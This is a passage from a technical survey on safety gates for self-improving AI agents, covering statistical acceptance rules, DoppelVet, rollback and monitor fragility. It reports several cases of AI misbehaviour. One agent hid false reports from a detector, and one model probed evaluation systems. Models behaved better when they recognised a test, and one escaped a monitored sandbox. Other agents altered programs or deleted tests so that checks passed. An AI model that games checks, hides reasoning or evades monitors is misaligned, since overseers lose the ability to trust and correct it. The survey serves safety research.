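Suppose the incumbent fails 20% of tasks, fixes to those failures add six points to the overall score, and performance on the other 80% changes by at most five points on average. That change can lower the overall score by at most 0.8 × 5 = 4 points, so the update gains at least two points overall. The gate also subtracts an allowance for measurement error from this minimum gain. With high probability, the total gain over the run is at least the sum of the resulting minimums.

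This rule stops working before the agent is perfect. An agent that fails 5% of the time can gain at most five points. If the gate allows a change of five points on the other tasks, the rule subtracts a possible loss of 4.75 points, and with two points of measurement error no candidate can pass. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule, which subtracts each candidate's measured losses instead of the largest change allowed. They prove that it can validate some improvements that the first rule can't.

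An experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming tasks, shows how often a strict gate can reject useful candidates. Three methods produced 96 candidates each. Repeated tests on held-out tasks suggested, with wide uncertainty, that between 26% and 39% of the candidates met the experiment's target for fixing failures while limiting other changes. The gate, which used 48 tasks per setting, validated two of the 288. It rejected one candidate whose fixes were worth an estimated 14.6 points because the lower confidence bound was 3.8 and the gate required five. Later runs on the held-out tasks confirmed that this candidate had an overall gain of at least 5.6 points.

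Correctly accepting one update guarantees nothing about later ones. Cai and colleagues prove this with an agent that solves one of four tasks and an update that lets it solve two. In one version of the example, the updated agent's next proposal solves a third task, while in the other, none of its later proposals change its performance. Both versions have the same initial agent, tests and first successor, so no measurement made during the first update can distinguish them. A gate that examines only the next step could therefore accept an improvement that ends all further progress.

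### Using the same test set again

Fresh cases are expensive when people have to label them. The image-classifier experiment used one pool of 49,968 images for both tests and drew a new random sample from it each time. Wu and colleagues prove that the error guarantee still holds for accuracy on the pool. The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy on new images, because a proposer can gradually learn what the pool contains.

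Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, make reuse safe by limiting what the agent can become. Before anyone looks at the test set, the operator fixes a family of permitted models. The test set must be large enough that, with high probability, the measured error of every model in the family is within ε of its true error. The gate then accepts a candidate only if

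- it belongs to the family, and
- its measured error is lower than the incumbent's by at least 2ε + τ.

The gate needs 2ε because the two measured errors may each be off by up to ε, in opposite directions. Every accepted update then lowers the true error by at least τ. This holds however the proposer adapts to the verdicts, because the measured error is within ε of the true error for every model in the family. The guarantee also doesn't weaken as the number of updates grows, but the gate can accept only a limited number because the error can't fall below zero. If the error starts at 20% and τ is one percentage point, the limit is 20 updates.

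The difficulty is the size of the family of models the agent can choose from. Wang and colleagues measure this size by VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family's models can label in every possible way. For a finite list of models, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler calculation. With a million candidates, about 9,700 test cases are enough to estimate the error of every candidate to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the agent may write any instruction of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ candidates, and the same precision takes about 640,000 cases. The number of cases needed grows in proportion to the length of the instruction.

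An agent that can keep adding tools, memory or model layers is not limited to a fixed family of models. Wang and colleagues prove that if the capacity of the models it can reach is unlimited, no number of examples guarantees successful learning for every possible source of data. Capacity therefore needs a cap, and the agent must not be able to change it, because an agent that gains from extra capacity has a reason to raise the cap.

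### When the agent influences its own data

These guarantees also do not cover updates that change which cases the system receives. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an architecture whose gates share an error budget. One gate, which builds on the statistical Gödel machine, calculates a lower confidence bound on the candidate's gain, then subtracts an allowance for how far the update might shift the data.

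Sengupta leaves open whether the error control still holds when the agent generates the data, the evaluator and the proposals. SEA's experiments don't settle this, because Sengupta left this gate out of the live coding tests to save time. If an assumption fails, the guarantee no longer applies, though the gate doesn't necessarily make more mistakes. Allowing for the data's response to an update requires a known bound on how strong that response is, and nobody has such a bound for a real shop. Small losses can also add up if the operator sets the rule's tolerance for them above zero.

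Cai and colleagues give a simpler correction. If an update changes the task mix by at most a share ρ, the real gain is at least the certified gain minus ρ. With a certified gain of five points and a shift of at most 3%, the real gain would be at least two points. For the refund shortcut, if impostors' share of requests rose from 2% to 20%, ρ would be 18%, enough to cancel most certified gains. The shop would also have to know ρ before deployment, when it can only guess how impostors will respond.

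Data can also shift for reasons unrelated to the agent. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulations, the ranking of models changed over time, so a bad update could look good for a while. The policy that had controlled bio-creep ended with a sensitivity of 63%, compared with 77% if the software had been left unchanged. Feng and colleagues suggest a full review by experts every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

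In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) lets the software decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The gate adjusts how readily it approves updates and how often the software abstains. If the data shift by only a limited amount at each step, the average loss is at most the penalty for abstaining plus a chosen margin. For the shop, abstaining would mean passing the customer to a person. An agent that did this with every customer would meet the guarantee, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how often the agent still does the work.

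### Certifying safety instead of a score

Most of these methods certify that an average score has risen. If the score is customer ratings, a larger test only makes the gate more likely to accept the refund shortcut. Wu and colleagues note that their guarantee does not bound catastrophic losses.

An operator can keep the same error budget but require each test to reject the hypothesis "the candidate's harm rate is above the limit" instead of "the candidate scores no higher than the incumbent". If the first version is within the limit and the kind of cases stays the same, then with 95% probability no version above the limit is ever deployed. Because the limit is fixed, small losses can add up to it but not past it, so the operator might also compare each candidate with the safest earlier version.

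The budget increases the number of trials needed to rule out rare harms. To certify a harm rate below 1 in 10,000, the first test under a 5% budget needs about 36,900 trials without a harm, compared with 30,000 for a single test outside the budget, and the hundredth needs about 122,200. A candidate with a true rate of 1 in 20,000 is within the limit but would pass the hundredth test only about 0.2% of the time. Later tests should therefore use even more trials and allow a few harms. Otherwise, candidates will need ever lower harm rates to have a reasonable chance of passing.

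A safety test can keep accepting updates long after improvements have run out. A candidate whose harm rate is half the limit is as easy to recognise at the ten-thousandth update as at the first, except that the test level is stricter. Growing evidence avoids Scrivens's limit most easily in this situation. The shop would still want a separate test of usefulness, and it could run that test first to avoid using its safety budget on candidates it doesn't want.

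The budget covers only sampling error. If the judging model doesn't recognise some kind of harm, it will miss that harm at every update, however small the test levels are.

For a rule such as "identity before refund", proof has an advantage when there are many updates, because a sound proof checker has no error rate to accumulate. The shop could require a proof of that rule for every update and save its error budget for harms that nobody can write as a rule, such as misleading a customer about the returns policy.

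## Experiments on checks that miss part of safety

A larger sample makes a measurement more precise, but it can't reveal anything the checker doesn't measure. If a gate checks only whether each refund went through and how the customer rated the chat, it could test the refund shortcut on a million honest customers and find nothing wrong. This can happen without the agent deceiving anyone (systems that respond to the check itself are a separate problem). The score can stay the same, unlike in cases where an update raises a bounded score while true quality falls.

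### Two updates with the same evidence

*DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem using Conveyor Belt Sushi, a small grid game in which an agent has to reach a destination without disturbing the sushi nearby. The existing checker reads the task reward and the number of steps, but not the game's separate safety score. When the researchers ran every possible update, they found four that reached the destination in five steps with a reward of 50. Two of these left the sushi alone and got a safety score of 50, while the other two displaced it and got 0.

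No threshold can separate these updates. Let r(u) be everything the checker reads about an update u, and let g be any rule that turns those readings into a decision. Then

if r(u) = r(v), then g(r(u)) = g(r(v)).

A stricter threshold rejects all four updates, and a looser one accepts all four. Recalibrating the score doesn't separate them either, so the gate needs evidence that is not in r.

Such pairs appeared in four of the six grid games and among written notes for customer-service agents. Of 364 pairs of slightly different notes, 168 earned exactly the same task rewards when replayed, and in 28 of those the two notes led to different safety outcomes.

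### Comparing an update with its double

DoppelVet is a gate that looks for a double of each candidate, an alternative update that the existing checker can't tell apart from it. It works in four steps:

1. Run the candidate on stored tasks from a copy of the agent's current state, and record everything the existing checker would read.
2. Generate alternatives. For the grid games, DoppelVet lists the possible programs. For a note, it changes one condition, such as what the agent must do before using a tool.
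3. Keep only the alternatives whose readings match the candidate's exactly, and choose the one whose visible behaviour differs most.
4. Replay both updates from the same state, show a judging model the two runs, and ask whether the candidate is riskier than the alternative. Ask again with the runs in the opposite order and average the two scores, because a model's judgement can depend on the order.

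DoppelVet doesn't use safety labels in any of these steps. It abstains if no alternative matches the readings but behaves differently, if the two orders lead to conflicting verdicts, or if the score falls between the acceptance and rejection thresholds. When it abstains, the incumbent stays in use.

The replays take most of the compute. With 20 alternatives and ten stored tasks, DoppelVet needs about 200 runs, followed by two calls to the judging model. The agent's state must also be replayable.

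Duan and colleagues measured detection with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful update gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. They tested nine judging models on 446 updates to grid-game programs and 265 customer-service conversations from simulated retail and airline desks.

| Judging model | Grid games, candidate alone | Grid games, compared | Conversations, candidate alone | Conversations, compared |
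|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.493 | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.651 | 0.970 | 0.694 | 0.786 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.752 | 0.940 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.895 | 0.937 |
| Average of all nine | 0.762 | 0.940 | 0.681 | 0.826 |

The judge in the "candidate alone" columns saw the candidate's whole run, not just its reward. For the two strongest models, this was enough in the grid games, and the comparison added almost nothing. The comparison helped them more in the conversations, where it is harder to tell from a single run whether the agent could have avoided a harm.

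The wording of the question also affected the results. When GPT-4.1 saw both runs but was asked to judge the candidate in absolute terms, its AUC in the grid games was 0.391, worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-32B did slightly better with that question than with a direct comparison. With thresholds set on separate data, a DoppelVet gate using Qwen2.5-32B had a false acceptance rate of 5% (10 of 186) and a true acceptance rate of 87% (226 of 260).

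The researchers then let 464 starting programs update themselves ten times, with each accepted candidate becoming the next program. They switched off monitoring and rollback so that only the gate could prevent harm. They counted a run as degraded if any accepted version did worse than the starting program on the hidden safety measure.

| Gate | Runs with a harmful update accepted | Runs degraded at some point | Runs degraded at the end |
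|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 47.41% | 30.39% | 7.76% |
| Judge sees the candidate alone | 19.40% | 10.78% | 4.74% |
| Four judges see the candidate alone | 12.72% | 6.68% | 3.88% |
| DoppelVet | 0.86% | 0.43% | 0% |

The fall from 30.39% to 0.43% is a fall from 141 programs to two. DoppelVet accepted about 90% of the safe updates it was offered, so it didn't achieve this by rejecting everything.

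Results with written notes were much weaker. Duan and colleagues used DoppelVet to choose one note from each pair with equal rewards, then tried the chosen notes in 176 new conversations. The agent broke a rule in 34 of them, compared with 40 when the original checker chose the notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the 28 pairs whose notes had different safety outcomes, DoppelVet picked the safer note 17 times, which is not clearly better than picking at random.

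A comparison also shows only which of two updates is safer, and both may be unsafe. In the conversation test behind the 0.826 figure, the second run in each pair had followed the rules. When a gate is in use, there would be no such guarantee about the second update.

Requiring an exact match can cause problems too. If the shop's checker also counts messages, a version of the refund shortcut that still verifies identity takes an extra message or two, so it no longer matches and DoppelVet discards it. DoppelVet might then compare the shortcut with another version that also skips the identity check, and find no difference in risk.

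### Searching for counterexamples

*Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a gate for Kicker, a personal health assistant whose updates change its standing instructions but not its model. The gate searches for a counterexample, meaning a test case in which the new instructions lead to a violation. In one test, the owner asks the assistant to handle routine email, and a message claims that reimbursement requires forwarding a medical summary to an outside company. Under one risky update, the assistant drafted an email containing private health details in two of three runs.

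When the gate finds a failure, it repeats the case to confirm it, then temporarily undoes parts of the edit to find the cause. It tries up to two repairs and tests the result on all the development cases. It adopts the new version only if the risk in its worst category of violation is at most 10% and no higher than in the current version's worst category, and if the assistant remains about as useful. Because the gate compares only the worst categories, a milder kind of violation can become more common without causing a rejection.

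The researchers tried two deliberately risky edits on three models, and the gate rejected 20 of 21 attempts, but that count overstates what the gate prevented. Eight of the rejections involved GPT-5.6 Sol, on which the edits caused at most one violation in 140 runs. Seven of those eight were for lack of usefulness. The gate mattered more on the smaller Qwen3-14B, where adopting the edits would have raised violations from 21 in 140 runs to 39 or 55.

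A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. For one edit on GPT-5.6 Luna, the search used up its 48 runs before it reached the health case on which the new instructions failed. A later test on all the development cases found the failure.

All 20 repairs that added standard clauses failed. In a separate test on GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model rewrote the instructions, and violations fell from 9 in 84 to none. A single handwritten rule about who can authorise what did equally well. The researchers had given that model general rules about authorisation, so the experiment doesn't show that this kind of search can discover a rule nobody has thought of.

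They also found two faults that no gate on instructions could have caught. The assistant's software stored a travel itinerary again within 11 minutes of its deletion, because the source messages were still there. And when the assistant had read-only permission, its software still forwarded a request to write a draft, and only the simulated email provider refused it.

### Keeping only what measured evidence supports

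The Self-Healing Harness, Tayebati and colleagues' gate on agent-written rules, keeps a rule only if measurements show that it helps. The replays that exposed 211 harmful fixes are good evidence that agents propose harmful rules, but the evidence that the gate improves agents overall is weaker. Agents with the harness had higher average task scores than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically significant. Nobody ran the same agents with every rule accepted immediately, so the gain could come from the rules rather than the gate.

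The metrics measure how reliably the agent completes tasks. An operator could add safety metrics, but the experiments included none. A rule that made the agent less careful with private data would therefore have passed the non-regression test if it left every task score unchanged.

Flaws in the checks also weakened the evidence. In the airline tests, the researchers set the length limit for replays in agent turns, but the simulator counted messages, so many replays stopped before the behaviour in question. During development, judging models marked agents down just for reading their own rules. This affected 14% of the judges' explanations until the researchers changed the instructions. The test of the whole rule set replayed only stored failures, which may not reproduce how many rules compete for the agent's attention in live work.

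The harness raised total spending to 1.72 times that of the unmodified agents, and runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

### Correcting for a generous evaluator

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes a gate that also tests its own evaluator. The operator freezes the candidate and scores it on fresh cases. On a separate sample, a more trusted procedure, such as human review, scores the same cases as the evaluator, to measure how far the evaluator exaggerates the candidate's gain. The gate then relies on

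certified gain = (measured gain − sampling allowance) − (measured exaggeration + sampling allowance).

The candidate must meaningfully improve at least one main objective, stay within a set margin of a fixed reference version on every protected ability, and pass fixed checks on matters such as permissions. It then runs on a limited share of real work, without being allowed to change itself, before it becomes permanent. Replacing the reference version requires its own test, and the losses allowed at each replacement add to the margin. If the margin is three points and two replacements may each lose two points, an ability can end up at most seven points below the original.

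Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation with no real agent. Each of 3,000 campaigns had ten candidates, about half of them harmful. Harmful candidates lowered the true score by 10 points, but the evaluator overstated their effect by 25 points, so they appeared to gain 15 and cleared the required 5. The gate accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 campaigns without the correction and in none with it. About three campaigns would be expected to contain no harmful candidates.

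The correction fails if the calibration cases are unrepresentative. In another simulation, the evaluator exaggerated by 5 points on the calibration cases but still by 25 on the test cases. Harmful candidates then appeared to gain 10 points after the correction, and the gate accepted at least one of them in each of the 3,000 campaigns.

Calibration also requires a lot of data. For a candidate 10 points above the required threshold, Lonkar's formula requires 16,913 test cases and 67,651 calibration cases for each measure, and these numbers cover only the first candidate. If people have to review the calibration cases, few operators could do this for every update.

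### What rollback cannot undo

Lonkar's gate restores the previous version of the agent if the limited trial goes badly. If the update changed the format of the agent's memory, the operator needs the old instructions, a snapshot of the old memory, and the matching tool versions. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* similarly recommends restoring a compatible set of components, because an old grasping policy may not work with a newer model or memory format.

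Even a perfect restoration can't reverse what has happened outside the system. Besides payments, *MMLA* (2026) lists disclosures and decisions that people have already made. If the refund agent has emailed a customer's address to an impostor, the impostor will still have it after last week's workflow is reinstated.

The effects of some actions can be offset. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses an established database method that pairs each step with one that compensates for it, such as a charge with a repayment. It sorts actions in advance into those that can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. *MMLA* suggests letting a new version propose irreversible actions but having a separately governed program decide whether to carry them out.

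Rollback can also cause harm. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes agents that restart from a saved state and repeat actions they already took. A refund agent restored to a moment just before a payment could pay twice. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey provide a rollback mechanism, and none tests whether an agent can undo the effects of its tools after its authority to use them has expired.

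The cause of a harm can also survive a rollback. Chen and colleagues point out that one successful attempt proves that an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place from which the unsafe content could return. Kicker's reappearing itinerary is a harmless example of such a return.

### When an update breaks a monitor

Operators often rely on monitors to catch what a gate misses, but an accepted update can invalidate a monitor's assumptions without changing the monitor itself. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* gives an example from robotics. A robot's policy often outputs commands on a standard scale, and other software converts them into movements using statistics from the training data. New data can change those statistics. Suppose a monitor blocks any command above 0.5, which used to mean 5 centimetres per second. After an update, 0.5 might mean 8 centimetres per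 second, so the robot could move faster than intended even though the monitor still enforces the same limit.

The survey describes similar problems elsewhere. A faster controller may exceed what a guard was designed for, and a revised reset routine may leave an object where the gripper can't reach it. In one simulated study, an agent made and saved its own success checker. The checker later passed 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. The run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% in two similar runs without the checker.

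In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan (2026) studied small classifiers that read a model's internal activity to detect things such as harmful requests or personal data. Duan trained the classifiers on two open language models, froze them and updated the models in 12 ways. Compressing the models' weights lowered a monitor's AUC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method. Monitors for personal data were the most fragile, and monitors for whether a model would refuse a request were the most robust.

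That ranking may not hold for other models. Duan's refusal monitors used the XSTest prompt set. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that standard monitors built on the same prompts lost roughly 0.08 to 0.10 AUC when a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, was trained further in refusal.

The damage is often repairable. Classifiers retrained on the updated model recovered most of the loss, so the model still represented the relevant information, but in a different form. Realigning the updated model's activity with the old model's, without any labelled examples, repaired all 111 failed monitors that Duan tried to fix. A gate could therefore test a candidate together with its monitors and repair any monitors that fail before the candidate takes effect. The physical-AI survey recommends recording which version each safeguard was tested with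 and marking the test as out of date when that version changes. Nobody has tried this over several generations of a robot that revises its own learning.

### From small environments to large systems

A small environment can settle some questions about large systems, because one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. The sushi game shows that a gate that checks only reward and number of steps cannot accept the safe route and still be sound. The same argument applies to any system, however capable, whose gate can't tell a safe update from an unsafe one.

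The percentages don't carry over in this way. The grid games come from a collection designed to contain hidden side effects, so 30.39% is weak evidence of how often ordinary updates do harm. Checking was also easier in the games than it would be for a real agent, because the experimenters could run every possible program, each program behaved the same way every time, and the game supplied a safety score. With customer-service notes, DoppelVet could try only some of the alternatives, and it counted two notes as equal if their rewards matched on two replays, though a third replay might have shown a difference.

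Small tests are also usually too short to reveal slow problems. Tayebati and colleagues saw the decline only as one agent accumulated dozens of rules, so a test of ten updates to a grid-game program could not have shown it.

An operator can get more relevant numbers by planting known faults in a copy of its own system. The shop could mix 50 harmful workflow changes into a month of ordinary proposals, in a copy that handles no real money, and count how many of the 50 the gate accepts. This would estimate the false acceptance rate for the kinds of harm somebody thought to plant.

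## Evidence that systems learn to pass the check

A candidate update that comes out of a long search or a training run may have been shaped by the same checks that judge it, so it can pass for reasons unrelated to safety. A planted fault, by contrast, stays the same however developers test for it.

Suppose the shop's checker is a judging model that reads test chats and looks for a proper identity check. The agent could come to pass it through:

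- selection: the agent proposes hundreds of workflows, a few happen to produce chats that the judge misreads as careful, and the gate accepts those few;
- training: the shop retrains the agent on the judge's scores, and the agent learns to write whatever the judge scores highly;
- recognition: the agent notices that test customers all have odd names, and checks identity only for them.

Selection can happen even when the candidate is not very capable, but recognition requires a model that can tell a test from live work, so it becomes more of a problem as models improve.

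### Selection for the checker's errors

The more candidates a system chooses from, the more likely it is to pick one that scored well because of a checking error. Suppose one candidate in 100 gets a perfect score through a fault in the checker, and no candidate scores as high without it. If the system keeps the best of ten candidates, the winner got its score through the fault about 10% of the time. With 300 candidates, this rises to 95%, although neither the checker nor the proposer has changed.

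*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system that improves itself by selection. The system keeps an archive of coding agents. In each iteration it picks parents from the archive, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system scores the new agent on coding tasks and discards it if it can no longer edit a codebase. The underlying language model stays the same.

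The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. Much of this was real improvement, since the evolved agents also did better with other underlying models and in languages the search had not used.

In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to get the agents to fix one of their own faults. The agents sometimes reported using a tool, such as running a test, when they had not. The researchers scored new versions on how rarely a detector caught these false reports. One version got a perfect score by hiding the false reports from the detector, although the researchers had explicitly told the agent not to interfere with detection. They could trace this because the archive keeps the history of every version.

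A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that the protection was too narrow. Zhang and colleagues explain that the agents could not change how the system maintained the archive or chose parents, but this protection didn't cover everything the detector relied on. A gate that used the detector's score would have accepted the false version ahead of any version that had actually fixed most of the problem.

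The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are. This could find agents that are good at improving themselves, but if descendants inherit a trick that fools the checker, each one that uses it would count in the ancestor's favour.

Models also attack checks without a search process driving them to. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a cybersecurity test that it had accidentally made unsolvable. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off an alarm but did no damage. AISI treats its counts of such attempts as lower bounds because the monitor can miss some. A gate designed for agents that aren't trying to get around it, such as Tayebati and colleagues', would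 need more protection against a model like this one.

### Training a model to please its grader

A model that does its job and a model that satisfies its grader's criteria behave identically when the grader rewards doing the job. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by changing what models believe about the grader. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

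Their method has four steps:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the automated grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite.
2. Train one copy of the model on these documents.
3. Train a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use each style.

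The measure is

grader gap = (rate of style A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of style A when the grader prefers B).

If the first copy uses style A in 80% of programs and the second uses it in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap.

The second authority is necessary because a model might reasonably infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that preliminary trials with one authority at a time had this problem. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preference in the prompt because a capable model may treat such a statement as a test.

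The method was checked on models whose aims were known. Three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b were trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps pointed to the right authority each time. In another version of the model, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original.

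They then tested several stages of a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader gap tended to grow as training went on. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

The most relevant test for a gate concerns honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise across about 300 runs per condition.

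| Stage of training | Model believes the grader rewards completing the task | Model believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

If the late version were proposed as an update to the early one, a gate that tested for broken promises when the models believed honesty was being graded would accept it as a safety improvement, because the rate falls from 24% to 9%. Under the other belief, the same update more than doubles the rate.

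These figures come from unfinished models, not the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents also made honesty more prominent in general, which probably explains why both early figures are well below the rate before the documents. Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something else in the documents favoured one authority. None of this easily explains why the gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 points.

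#### Why training spreads traits that nobody rewards

Training does not need to reward a trait for it to spread. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the process with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection. Let s be 1 if an answer has some trait and 0 if it doesn't, and let ω be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The change in the trait's frequency T is

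ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance over the model's answers before the step.

Suppose 20% of the refund agent's answers contain a reassuring phrase that the judge tends to mistake for an identity check. A training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.4 and of all others by 0.9. The covariance between the phrase's presence and the multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 − 0.2 = 0.08, so the share of answers containing the phrase rises to 28%. The phrase only has to be more common in answers that score well for this to happen, even if the judge's instructions never mention it.

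In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, a trait spread when it was correlated with answer quality and declined when the correlation was negative, although the reward was the same in both cases. Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model on arithmetic questions that came with a user's suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. Their estimate closely followed the measured change in how much wrong suggestions swayed the model. Agreement was expected, because the equation is true by definition for a trait of this kind. An operator can use the equation to track a trait from one step to the next, but not to decide which traits to track.

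Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, goes further and tries to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Seeking reward is one such strategy, because working out what the current grader rewards helps in every environment, while learning that the shop's judge rewards a certain phrase helps only in the shop.

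An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests the same thing. Even when reward-seeking reasoning was very unlikely at the start, enough variety in training could make it dominant by the end. A common remedy for an agent that has fitted itself to one test is to add many different tests to its training. If the toy result holds for large models, this remedy could replace a narrow trick with a general habit of pleasing graders. So far this is a prediction backed by a toy model, and the o3 experiment doesn't test it because it followed one run and did not vary the training mix.

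Models in use also behave in ways consistent with this. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that current models routinely take unintended actions to score well, including playing down problems in their work. But cheating doesn't prove that a model is a reward-seeker, because it may have learned one narrow trick without representing the grader at all. A reward-seeker may also behave perfectly as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

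### Recognising a test

The self-referential candidate in the impossibility proof has to compute the gate's verdict, but a language model can do damage just by guessing whether anyone is testing it.

Models now often guess that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, though considering the possibility is weaker than believing it. Models seldom mention this awareness in their answers. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

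A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for a gate only if it changes the model's behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), a researcher at Apollo Research, reports experiments that manipulated this awareness directly. Removing it increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding it reduced that behaviour. Tests therefore make such a model look safer than it is.

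The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises a test. Suppose the refund agent never skips the identity check when it recognises a test, but skips it in 5% of other chats. If it recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%. The real rate is 5% if it never mistakes a live customer for a test. Running 30,000 more test chats would only estimate the 1% more precisely. DoppelVet's comparison of paired runs wouldn't help either if the agent recognised both replays and behaved well in both.

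Nobody has published the equivalent of this calculation for a leading model. Anthropic used tools that read the internal activity of Mythos 5.2, and in 43% of audit transcripts a judging model connected awareness of a test to a choice Mythos 5.2 made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. That objection seems right. A model that flags a suspected test but behaves as it would anyway does no harm to a gate, and the 43% figure doesn't distinguish that model from one that behaves better because it suspects a test.

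#### Less to read in the reasoning

AISI's results suggest that reading a model's written reasoning for signs that it has noticed the test will become less reliable. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes. A model that can do this can surely also notice a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

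Recent models were also better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to continue doing so over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't report how often models do this without being told to.

In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. These figures exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Because the models were asked to escape, the test doesn't show whether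 they would choose to do so on their own.

In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind these results, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A model's internal activity may hold information that its text leaves out. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic monitor that found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. But Duan found that fine-tuning often breaks such monitors.

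### What a formal checker changes

A system cannot pass a proof check by sounding reassuring, because tone does not affect whether a line is valid. Recognizing a test does not help either if the proof covers every possible input, since those inputs include both test chats and live chats. For example, an agent that checks identity only for customers with odd names has no valid proof of "identity before refund".

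Even when a program must come with a proof, selection can still favor programs that exploit gaps in the specification. Suppose the shop asks for a program that sorts pending refunds by date and requires a proof that the output is in date order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. To rule it out, the specification must also require that the output contain exactly the refunds in the input. A proposer that searches for any program with a proof will tend to find such gaps, because a program that returns nothing usually needs a shorter proof than a useful one.

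The other weakness is that the proof may be about the wrong program. Banerjee and colleagues cite a study of agents that add annotations to a program so that a verifier can prove it correct. Some agents, including ones built on leading models such as Claude, subtly changed the program instead, and the changed program passed with a valid proof. Earlier researchers had checked for changes by comparing the two programs as text, which missed these changes, so the agents' reported success rates were too high.

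In Banerjee and colleagues' own experiments, the competing methods' violations on the two Dafny tasks were of this kind. Their rates would be tolerable in a tool whose output somebody reads, but a gate that keeps whatever passes would regularly accept false successes. Banerjee and colleagues also cite agents that were supposed to repair code but deleted the failing tests. They attribute such failures to choosing agents only by their score on a fixed and often small set of examples.

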